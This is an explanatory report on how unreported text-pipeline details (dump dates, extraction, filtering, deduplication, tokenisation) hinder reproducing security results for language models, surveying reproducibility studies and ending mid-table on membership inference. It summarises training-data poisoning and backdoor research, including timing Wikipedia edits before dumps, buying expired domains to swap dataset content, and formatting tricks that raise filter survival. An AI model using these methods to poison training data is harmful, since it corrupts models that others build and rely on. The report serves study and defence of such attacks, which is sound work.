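# Reproducing security results for language models when the text pipeline is not fully reported

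## The text pipeline and what it means to reproduce a security result

Language models learn from large collections of text, as do the classifiers that catch spam, flag machine-written essays or guess who wrote an anonymous post. The text pipeline is everything that happens to that text between its source and the model: taking a fixed copy, stripping out markup, discarding apparent junk, removing duplicates, standardizing characters and splitting the result into units that a program can count. The pipeline matters to anyone checking a security result, because authors often name the source but leave out much of the rest.

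English Wikipedia, for example, supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), BERT's developers advise anyone repeating their work to download "the latest" dump. A dump, or snapshot, is a fixed copy of a changing source. Wikipedia makes a new one twice a month, so which dump is the latest depends on when someone downloads it.

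### One sentence, two training files

Suppose two careful researchers, Ana and Ben, each try to rebuild a corpus described only as "Wikipedia". Ana starts in early June and Ben at the end of the month. Both come across the invented passage below, in which LINK and CELL stand in for the real wiki codes and a slash marks a line break.

| Stage | Ana's text | Ben's text |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 1 June: `LINK(World Health Organization, WHO) staff re-opened the café. / CELL(Seats) CELL(48)` | 20 June: `LINK(World Health Organization, WHO) staff re-opened the old café. / CELL(Seats) CELL(48)` |
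| Extraction | `WHO staff re-opened the café. / Seats 48` | `WHO staff re-opened the old café.` |
| Filtering | `WHO staff re-opened the café.` | `WHO staff re-opened the old café.` |
| Deduplication | `WHO staff re-opened the café.` (two copies) | `WHO staff re-opened the old café.` (one copy) |
| Normalisation | `who staff re-opened the cafe.` | `WHO staff re-opened the old café.` |
| Tokenisation | `who · staff · re · opened · the · cafe` | `WHO · staff · re-opened · the · old · café.` |

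Between the two snapshots, an editor added the word "old". Extraction turns markup into plain text. Ana's tool keeps table cells and Ben's drops them, but both keep the word the link displays, not the title of the linked page. Filtering removes documents or lines by a rule or a score. Ana deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, which removes her table row too, so the difference in extraction disappears. Differences do sometimes cancel out this way, which is one reason a missing detail can be harmless.

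Deduplication removes copies. Another article repeats the sentence with one word changed. Ana removes only exact copies, so she keeps both versions, while Ben removes near copies too. Normalisation maps variant characters or spellings to one form. Ana lowercases everything and strips accents, while Ben leaves his text unchanged. The tokeniser comes last and is the program and vocabulary that split text into units called tokens. Ana's splits at spaces and punctuation and discards the punctuation. Ben's splits only at spaces, so the full stop stays attached to the word "café".

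Neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake, but their files differ. The sentence becomes six tokens in each file, and only "staff" and "the" match. In Ana's file, the World Health Organization's acronym has also become the pronoun "who". An attack on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the words that appear near each word, would therefore have a different target in each file. Most modern language models use tokenisers with a learned vocabulary of word fragments, which changes the token boundaries again. Someone must then choose which documents the training run draws, how often and in what order.

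### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means repeating a study with the original data and method to see whether you get the reported result. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or an independent implementation.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed usage across many fields and found that these meanings seem to be the most common, but that economists and political scientists tend to say "replication" for everything and some authors swap the two words. She traced the swap to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the swapped definitions until 2020 for the badges it puts on papers that pass artifact evaluation, a check that a paper's code and data are available, run, or return its results. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains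 the switch. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Results Reproduced" badge means now. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) still lists inconsistent terms among the obstacles to reproducible work in machine learning.

Ana and Ben set out to reproduce a result, but without the original file each is working with new data, so their work is closer to a replication. If they don't get the same result, they cannot easily tell whether the claim is false or their text is different. This problem occurs in security research. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes one study that cited a dataset with several versions without specifying which, and another that released the raw data but not the script that processed it.

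### The kinds of result, and how researchers score them

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a form of this in which the behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text plus a few documents in which a trigger came just before gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100.

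Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) classifies it as a privacy attack that an attacker can mount with only query access to the model. Testing the attack requires a reliable list of what was in the training data. If a filter removed a paragraph before training, a researcher who works from the raw source will wrongly label that paragraph as training data.

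Training-data extraction is an attack that gets a generative model to output passages from its training data. This report always uses the attack's full name to distinguish it from extracting text from markup. Researchers count successes by comparing the output with the training text, and they can miss a match if an accent has been stripped from one of the two.

Evasion happens after training. The attacker alters a text so that a classifier mislabels it, but a human reader would hardly notice the change. One simple method is to replace a letter with an accented lookalike, which fails if the classifier's pipeline strips accents first.

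Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text, or which model generated it. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt a system that identifies the model using each token's predictability, word frequencies and grammar. Ana's pipeline would have removed some of that evidence before the text reached the classifier.

Two measures are common. The first, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that meet the attack's stated goal. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. If the model switches on 240 of 300 triggered prompts, the rate is 80%. This rate means little alone, since a model that always answered in German would score 100%. They therefore report a second measure, how often the model stays in English when there is no trigger.

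The AUC suits attacks that produce a score. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose three texts from the training data score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three texts from outside it score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The text at 0.9 scores higher than all three outside texts, and the other two training texts each score higher than two of them. The training text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. Now suppose deduplication had removed a second copy of the text at 0.7, so the model learned it less well and its score fell to 0.25. The training text would score higher in only six pairs, and the AUC would drop to 0.67.

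An attack can have a good AUC and still be impractical. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) warn about low base rates, because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when negatives vastly outnumber positives. A test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members will flag 10,000 of every million.

### Why the pipeline matters more in security

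When researchers compare the accuracy of two models trained on the same file, many of the file's quirks affect both models and cancel out. This helps less in security research because the claims are often about what happened to a few particular texts.

The pipeline determines what training text an attacker can alter. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a Wikipedia dump is a static copy. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, an edit made just before the copying program reaches the page stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor reverts it moments later. An attacker can also buy advertising space on a huge number of pages, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that the content of automatically placed ads does not appear in the plain text that crawlers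 collect.

Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then simulated an attack by replacing real comments with their own. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Deduplication made no difference. Multiplying the three shares, an attacker's comment would reach the final corpus from about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would have to try roughly 186,000 pages.

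That figure applies to one pipeline. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds fluent but wrong text to crawlers, through the filtering steps of three public training corpora. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. To get 250 of these documents into the corpus, an attacker would need crawlers to collect about 490 for C4 and about 250,000 for DCLM. The description "We trained on filtered web text" would fit either pipeline. Small details of form can matter just as much. For the output of crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages, adding a full stop to each paragraph raised survival from 16.4% to 91.9%, presumably because of a rule much like Ana's.

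Anyone repeating an experiment also needs to know at which point in the pipeline a defence acts on the text. Zhang and colleagues used a set of backdoored film reviews that other researchers had released along with ONION, a defence that deletes triggers. The released file contained the reviews with the triggers already deleted, so Zhang and colleagues had to put each trigger back in its recorded place before they could test anything. Somebody who missed this would have measured the attack on reviews that contained no triggers.

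The "poisoning rate" also depends on its denominator. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The attack worked about equally well despite this more than twentyfold difference in rate. The number of documents is therefore the more useful figure for this kind of attack, though authors still need to state whether they counted before or after filtering.

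Shares of documents and shares of tokens are also easy to confuse. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words. On a page of 1,000 words, such a comment makes one poisoned document but less than 4% of the words, so if every page were that long, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.005% of the text. Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, but their figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's is a share of a corpus after filtering. If both were measured at the same stage, the comments' share would probably be larger, so the mismatch does not weaken their argument, but readers could not work that out from the two percentages alone.

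### When two runs disagree

Sometimes a reproduced result differs from the original only because of the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a model's starting weights. Changing the seed shifts the result a little even when everything else stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 pretraining set-ups with three seeds, 72 models in all, and plotted the lowest and highest values along with the average. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the noise, but a later run that falls within the range does not contradict the original result.

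Differences in the pipeline can change results much more. Skurla and colleagues used the same public dataset, official training and test sets, and seed as the original study. They scored the system by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes. For one version of the English detector, the original study reported 0.740, its released code gave 0.603, and the new implementation gave 0.810. Neither of the last two scores is within 5% of the published figure, the threshold Olszewski and colleagues use to count a result as reproduced.

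Reusing the seed does not guarantee the same result, because different code uses random numbers differently. Still, a gap of 0.2 looks too big to come from seeds alone. Skurla and colleagues found other possible causes. The original paper describes a random split between training and validation data, but the code splits by topic. The code also lacks the published rule for when to stop training. The word-frequency features depend on how the tokeniser's output lines up with an outside word list, and different versions of a software library gave slightly different output. Only some of these differences are in the text pipeline, and we cannot tell from the three scores how much each one contributed. One finding also changed direction. Adding word-frequency and grammar features raised the score from 0.740 to 0.810 in the original paper but lowered it from 0.810 to 0.796 in the new implementation,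 a drop small enough that it may be noise.

The remaining possibility is that one of the studies is wrong. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Data snooping, in which a model trains on information it would not have in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of them. The pipeline can easily introduce it, for instance when near copies of one document end up in both the training and test data. Rerunning the original code will not expose this. Olszewski and colleagues point out that if bad code produced a false claim, a reproduction using that code will return the same wrong number. Ana and Ben built their own files, so they have a better chance of noticing a problem, but an error in the original study would at first look to them like one more difference between pipelines.

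## How often the details are missing

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tried to run other people's code. In machine-learning security, Olszewski and colleagues did this on the largest scale. They collected 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and two reviewers checked whether each paper described its method and came with data and code. The team then tried to run every repository it could find. The project took about eight person-years.

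The team found code for 298 of the 744 papers, or 40%. Of these repositories, 56% did not run, even though the team allowed up to an hour to fix each one. Another 20% (59 repositories, or 8% of all 744 papers) ran and returned the published result. About 4% gave a different result. The rest ran but lacked an argument, file or output needed for a comparison with the paper; for example, one program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!".

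The team would probably have got some of the failed code to work with more than an hour per repository. A paper without code can also be repeatable. Olszewski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Edward Raff, who wrote his own code from the descriptions in 255 machine-learning papers and reproduced the published results for 62%. So the 8% is the share of papers whose released code reproduced the published result under these conditions, and the share of sound results could be much higher.

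Data caused many of the difficulties. About 36% of the papers relied on data that the authors had collected but not released. Only 22% of the repositories fixed the split between training and test sets, so a second run could easily use a different one.

Preprocessing, the work done on raw data before training, also caused problems. Olszewski and colleagues found raw data without a processing script, and instructions that never mentioned preprocessing or left out the script for attaching labels to the examples. They describe such failures but do not count them, so we don't know what share of the 56% these failures caused. The most common problem was software packages. Often the authors had not said which version they used, and the current one did not work.

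An unstated package version can also be a missing pipeline detail, because tokenisers and markup-stripping tools usually come as packages. A wrong version that crashes is easy to notice, but if it runs and produces slightly different text, as happened to Skurla and colleagues with one library, the only sign may be a score that is slightly off.

### What artifact evaluation achieves

Conferences introduced artifact evaluation partly to fix these problems. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068) in the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to set up a committee. The test was weak because it pooled all four conferences when only one had a committee, and it covered just three years of evaluation. The team also followed the instructions for 19 evaluated USENIX papers and agreed with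 the committee's badges for 15 of them.

Their follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), had a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers on all areas of security from four other conferences between 2013 and 2023. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and the wireless-security conference WiSec, had run artifact evaluation since 2017, and the other two had not. The team found artifacts for 579 papers and got 35% of the artifacts to run. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had an artifact that ran and was also designed to reproduce the paper's results. However, the share of papers that came with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023.

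At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 54 percentage points for the gap. At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27, so evaluation may have made no difference there. Olszewski and colleagues think the results differ because ACSAC's evaluators work with authors for about a month, so authors can fix problems as they come up, while WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome. This is plausible, but the two intervals overlap a good deal. Authors also chose whether to submit their artifacts for evaluation, so some of ACSAC's gap may come from careful authors being more likely to take part.

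In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) examined 97 artifacts from ACSAC and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, no more than six years apart. Each artifact had earned a badge after independent evaluators used it to reproduce key claims. The researchers allowed about an hour per artifact and did not contact the authors.

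*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports that 12 of 97 artifacts could not be found or lacked essential parts. Another 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers would not have at hand, and 19 failed to run within an hour. That left 43, of which 23 were easy to reuse, meaning they took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

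A badge still seems to be decent evidence that an artifact worked once, though weaker evidence that it works now. The ISI team had no comparison group of artifacts without badges, and it tested whether the materials were usable, not whether the papers' claims were right. In the 2025 follow-up, Olszewski and colleagues got about two-thirds of the 22 artifacts with a "reproduced" badge to run, compared with 35% of all artifacts. The failures in this small badged group came mainly from unreleased datasets and special hardware.

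The rules have also become stricter since most of these papers appeared. USENIX Security now requires every accepted paper to qualify for the "available" badge, with an archived copy at a permanent address, according to its *Badges* page. IEEE S&P had no evaluation process when Olszewski and colleagues wrote their first study, but its *Evaluation* page now describes one. So the share of papers with code is probably higher today than the 40% they reported.

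But a paper can still earn a badge without reporting its full pipeline. The "available" badge covers the artifacts that the authors list in their paper, so a team that forgot to list its extraction script could still qualify. The "functional" badge requires the key components "described in the paper" and the data needed to run the experiments, according to secartifacts, a site that hosts evaluation criteria for security conferences. An evaluator might accept a ready-made file of tokens even if nobody could rebuild it from the original source.

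### Papers about language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed the text and experimental design of 72 papers on language models and security from eight security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two of the 15 reviewers assessed each paper for nine pitfalls. They found at least one in every paper, and the authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely to be present.

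Six of the nine concern data or the length of the input:

| Pitfall | What can go wrong | Papers where present, at least in part | Papers where likely | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Authors train on scraped text without checking its integrity | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Test data, or data unavailable in practice, gets into training | 20 | 27 | 10 |
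| Model collapse | Authors train on text that other models wrote | 10 | not given | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the program cuts part of it off | 18 | 6 | 10 |

The "likely" column needs some caution. Reviewers used it when they had no direct evidence but the circumstances suggested a problem, for instance when a test set had been online before the model's training data was collected. More than half of the leakage cases are of this type. Reviewers also agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

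The finding that every paper had a pitfall also depends heavily on one that is not in the table. In 62 of the 72 papers, the authors did not fully identify the model they used, and none discussed this. To test whether it matters, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector and ran it with different dated versions of GPT-4. One version caught 82% of the hateful tweets and another caught 41%. The description "we used GPT-4" fits both versions, just as "we used Wikipedia" fits both Ana's file and Ben's.

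To measure the effect of leakage, they fine-tuned the code model CodeT5+ to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones in three collections of software functions. They then trained more models with part of the test set mixed into the training data. The F1 score rose almost linearly with the amount leaked. Adding 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11, which could easily make an ordinary detector look like an advance.

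They then looked for leakage in models already on the market and found none. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes) from PrimeVul, one of the collections, and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 functions. No model completed any message or function, even approximately. They also searched the Common Crawl snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper and found no pages from the projects in PrimeVul.

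This is encouraging but not conclusive. The vendors' silence about their training data may have done no harm in this case. However, a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and the newer models in the test were presumably trained on much more than the crawls listed for GPT-3. Evertz and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage.

Context truncation depends more directly on the text pipeline, because the tokeniser determines how long an input is. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model that could read at most 512 tokens at a time. Evertz and colleagues used the tokeniser of CodeT5, an earlier relative of CodeT5+, to count the tokens in the vulnerable functions of the same three collections. About half of the functions were too long for such a model (18,907 of 37,409, adding up their counts). The share ranged from 42% in one collection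 to 65% in another.

For one real vulnerability, the faulty line comes after the cut-off, so the model never receives it. The team did not measure how many detections are lost this way. They measured only the length of the functions, and a long function may have its flaw near the top. Still, when a paper reports neither the limit nor the tokeniser, readers cannot tell how many test cases the model received in full.

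The last case study dealt with training on machine-written data. Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 50,000 samples of Python code, had it write a new set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for ten generations. Each generation's output was harder for the original model to predict than the one before, and the output also became more variable. The set-up was extreme because each new training set consisted entirely of the previous model's output. We can learn little from it about a corpus in which a few percent of the pages are machine-written, but it is a reason to report the proportion of such pages.

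### When preprocessing is missing, and when running the code is not enough

In *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*, Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eight systems that leading venues had published over the previous four years. These systems look for intruders in a record of which programs opened which files and connections. The team ran into incomplete or broken code, missing documentation, unclear descriptions of the experiments, and datasets or detailed preprocessing steps that were unavailable.

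Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) make a similar complaint in *PIDSMAKER*. They write that earlier work in the same field used inconsistent preprocessing pipelines, non-standard data splits, and incompatible labels and metrics, which makes detectors hard to compare. Pasquier also worked on the 2025 study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

The data here are system logs, so the details don't carry over to Wikipedia or web pages, but the difficulty is much the same. Someone has to decide which events to keep and how to combine them, just as Ana had to decide which lines to keep, and a detector cannot find an attack in events that preprocessing has removed.

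Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited a newer kind of work, in which language models reproduce, exploit or repair known software vulnerabilities. Of 104 papers, 59 had an artifact he could reach in August 2026. Two others had artifacts that were reachable at first, but their anonymous peer-review links expired before he could download the files.

Chen then ran a sample of 18 artifacts. Ten completed their stated workflow as supplied, and one more did so after he repaired its software environment. The other seven failed, mainly because their lists of required packages were missing or incompatible. In four artifacts, the workflow also depended on outside services or datasets. Again, these results can't separate preprocessing from the rest.

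His most useful finding is that code can run and still not test the vulnerability it is meant to. He examined a benchmark of 102 cases, each meant to demonstrate one known vulnerability. In 58 of them, the identifier inside the script differed from the one on the folder, and in some of these the script tested a different flaw. For 30 cases, he could also run the test on a version of the software in which the flaw had been fixed. A valid test should not report the flaw in that version, but 20 still did. One script was meant to exploit a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but it crashed the program with an invalid input that would crash any version.

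Chen calls his results exploratory, and all of these cases come from one benchmark, so the two-thirds failure rate may not hold elsewhere. The lesson still applies to text, because a backdoor test would also have run without errors on the film reviews that Zhang and colleagues received with the triggers missing.

### What the counts leave out

The large surveys recorded broad facts, such as whether a paper had code and whether the code ran. None recorded how many papers give the date of a Wikipedia dump, name the extraction tool or state the filtering rules. The surveys can therefore understate or overstate how well papers report their text pipelines. A repository may fail because of an obsolete package even though the paper describes its corpus precisely. Another may produce the right number from a file of already tokenized text whose origin nobody can trace.

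Several of the studies are also only partly about text, or not about text at all. The 744 papers include work on images, speech and malware. Many of the 2,009 papers in the follow-up involve no machine learning, and intrusion logs and exploits differ from ordinary prose. None of these percentages is therefore the share of text-attack papers with an unreported pipeline.

A more serious gap is that the surveys rarely measured how a missing detail affects a result. Evertz and colleagues did so for leakage and model versions, but not for extraction or filtering. Measuring the effect requires filling in the missing detail in several ways and comparing the results. That takes far more work than noting that a file is absent, which is probably why many more studies count omissions than measure their effects.

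### Why authors leave details out

There is less evidence about why details are missing, because the large surveys examined papers and code but did not interview authors. The best-documented reasons are data licences and privacy. Olszewski and colleagues found 269 papers whose authors had not made their data available. The authors gave a reason for 26 of these, citing sensitive data for about 7% of the 269 papers and proprietary data for 3%. Other authors may have had a good reason that they did not state, so 10% is a minimum for the share with a good reason. A restriction on sharing a text does not normally stop anyone from describing how they processed it.

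Page limits are a common excuse for missing details, but none of these studies tested whether they cause the omissions. They might explain why a paper omits forty filtering rules, but they are a poor explanation for omitting the date of a dump, which takes three words. Authors can also put longer material in an appendix, and Olszewski and colleagues praise one paper for doing this with its model settings.

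Inherited scripts probably also contribute to missing details. A student may take over a processing script from someone who has left the group, and nobody reads it closely because it works. The evidence for this is only anecdotal. Chen found that one project's anonymous repository was a copy of another project's, and in their follow-up Olszewski and colleagues describe an artifact that broke because an outside developer had changed code it relied on. These cases show that researchers depend on other people's code, but not that they failed to understand it.

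The remaining explanation is that authors regard some tools as too standard to mention. Nobody has tested this directly either, but the follow-up contains a good example. To sort papers by topic, its authors extracted the text from PDF files with a package called PyPDF2, removed special characters and very common words, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and fed the result to BERT. They do not give the version of PyPDF2, the list of common words, or the program that found the dictionary forms. The topic labels are a minor part of the paper, and a different word list would probably change few of them. But the authors spent more than four person-years on reproducibility, so they probably left out these details because the steps were so routine that it didn't occur to them to say more.

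## Snapshot dates: which version of the corpus was used

Ana's and Ben's files began to differ at the first stage, because Ana used Wikipedia's dump of 1 June and Ben used the one of 20 June. If they had reported those dates, a reader could have started from the same two dumps and ruled out one source of disagreement. Even a dated dump does not show Wikipedia at a single moment, and somebody may download a dump weeks after the text in it was collected.

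### How Wikipedia makes a dump

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe how Wikipedia dumps worked in 2022. English Wikipedia started a new dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. The system divided the articles into blocks by ID number and ran several copying jobs at once, each going through its own block in order. A complete dump still took nearly a day.

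Articles in the same dump therefore date from different hours. Suppose one job copies article A at 02:00 and another copies article B at 20:00. The dump will leave out an edit made to A at 03:00 but include one made to B at 19:00. Carlini and colleagues found many such pairs when they plotted the edits made around the dump of 1 June 2022. The dump does not list when each article was copied, but researchers can work out the rough time afterwards from Wikipedia's public edit history, which records the time of every change. For that dump, the uncertainty averaged less than half an hour.

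This spread of almost a day rarely matters for ordinary training. Articles often go several days between edits, so most of the text is the same whichever hour the job arrived. The spread does matter when a claim depends on a late change to a particular page, as claims in security research tend to.

### Why a download date is not enough

A download date gives only the latest possible date for the text. If the 2022 schedule already applied in 2018, a study described only as using text "downloaded in January 2018" could have used any of at least three dumps, including those of 20 December, 1 January and 20 January. The researchers might also have used an older copy already on their server.

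The advice from BERT's developers to take "the latest" dump has the same problem on a larger scale. Anyone who follows it now will start from text about eight years newer than BERT's. The open training corpus RedPajama is easier to trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) states that RedPajama uses the Wikipedia dump of 20 March 2023. That date and the language edition together identify the source file.

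If nobody has kept the right dump, a researcher can partly reconstruct it from the edit history by taking the last version of each article before the stated date. The result should be close to the original dump, but it will lack pages that Wikipedia has since deleted, and it will be wrong for some articles that changed on the day of copying. These differences are probably harmless for a general language model, but the missing pages could matter in a poisoning study.

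### When the date is part of the attack

Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison by editing articles shortly before they are copied into a dump. Each edit must be made before its article is copied, but not so early that editors have time to undo it. The estimate therefore depends on how well an attacker can predict the copying time and on how quickly editors revert bad changes.

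Most of the team's predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. They added roughly another 30 minutes for uncertainty about the true copying times and concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copy. To measure how fast editors respond, they identified reversions in 18 months of edits by the phrases editors typically use in their comments. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the previous edit.

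The final estimate is stricter than those two figures suggest. For each article, the team had an earliest and a latest possible copying time. They counted an edit as a failure if it came after the earliest time, even though it might still have got in. If it came before, they required it to survive until the latest time. The estimated share of successful edits is the average, over all articles, of

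*t* × (1 − *r*)

where *t* is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise, and *r* is the probability that somebody reverts it before the latest one. Suppose the possible copying times for an article span 40 minutes and the edit lands 20 minutes before they begin. It must then survive for an hour, so it contributes 0.32 to the average. An edit that lands one minute after they begin contributes nothing. With the best choice of timing, the average came to 0.065, so at least 6.5% of articles would have carried the attacker's text into the dump.

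The estimate is an "at least" figure only if the attacker can edit every article. In practice, Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts, and Carlini and colleagues say poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate. Two other assumptions make it too low. They allowed only one attempt per article, and they assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes editors look faster than they are. The team made no edits, so nobody has tested the figure directly.

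An attacker may need to poison far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. At a 6.5% success rate, inserting the 250 poisoned documents that worked for Souly and colleagues would take about 3,850 edits. That many within a day would probably attract attention, but an attacker who wanted to change what a model learns about one subject might need far fewer.

The language edition matters too. Using the same method on 35 other editions, the team found 22 that were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their copying times are easier to predict.

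A replication that uses a dump from the wrong date can miss the effect completely. If an attacker changed a page just before the 1 June dump and an editor reverted the change the next morning, the poisoned text would be in Ana's dump but not in Ben's. Ben could search his dump thoroughly, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the attack had never happened.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences. The first was for Wikipedia to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so about 90% of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. The second was to hold each copy for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors made during that time. Judging by their data, editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism by a factor of five. A dump made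 this way would combine one day's text with the next day's corrections, which researchers would need to know when interpreting its date. The team reported the problem to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so the 2022 procedure may have changed since.

### Datasets that are lists of links

A Wikipedia dump stays the same after its release, but many large datasets consist only of links, and each user downloads the content separately. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions. The captions never change, but a website's owner can replace an image at any time.

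Carlini and colleagues downloaded the images in April and August 2022 and compared them with the original November 2021 release. They counted 175 million changed images (43% of the dataset) in April and 183 million (45%) in August.

Some of that change may come from how it was measured. LAION had not kept the original image files, so the team compared lists of numbers that an image model had computed from the images, and counted any image with a similarity below 0.99 as changed. The count reached 175 million in the first five months but rose by only 8 million in the next four, far less than it should have if websites were replacing images at a steady rate. Differences in how LAION and the later team downloaded or resized the images could explain part of the first increase.

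An older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, allows a firmer comparison because the researchers had the files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The team checked this using cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if even one byte does. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing these hashes. A user who rejects every image whose hash doesn't match is safe from substituted images but, in this case, also loses 1.8 million images, most of which presumably changed for innocent reasons.

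An attacker can exploit these changes by buying expired web domains. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the LAION images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. They looked for signs that somebody had already attacked LAION-400M this way and found none. Even a new dataset is vulnerable, because domains can expire while the links are being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

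These examples involve images, but a text corpus that consists of a list of web addresses has the same weakness. Its users need to report the version of the list and the date they downloaded the pages.

### How dates alone can look like membership inference

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers who want to test membership inference often have to guess what a model was trained on. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues released WikiMIA, a test set that uses dates to label passages as members or non-members of the training data. The members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of a model trained between those dates probably includes the first group and cannot include the second.

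Shi and colleagues also proposed an attack, Min-K% Prob, which uses the tokens in a passage that the model gives the lowest probabilities. If even those are fairly probable, the attack labels the passage a member. It reached an AUC of 0.74 against LLaMA-30B.

This score has another possible explanation. A page about an event in 2023 contains dates, names and phrases that were rare or unknown when the model was trained, so the model will give them low probabilities whether or not it has memorized any particular page from before 2017.

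Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this idea in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They wrote a rule that finds all the dates in a passage and labels the passage a member if the latest date is before 2023, without querying a language model. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the rule found 52.3% of members, while the best published attack found 43.2%. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the passages, and it found 94.7% of the members in the rest.

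Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently did much the same in *SoK*, a review of membership-inference research. Their classifier counted common words and reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

The problem extends well beyond WikiMIA. The table gives results from Das and colleagues for seven text collections, as the percentage of members found at the stated false alarm rate.

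| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier or rule with no access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017; events after 2022 | Found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books known to be memorised by GPT-3; books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
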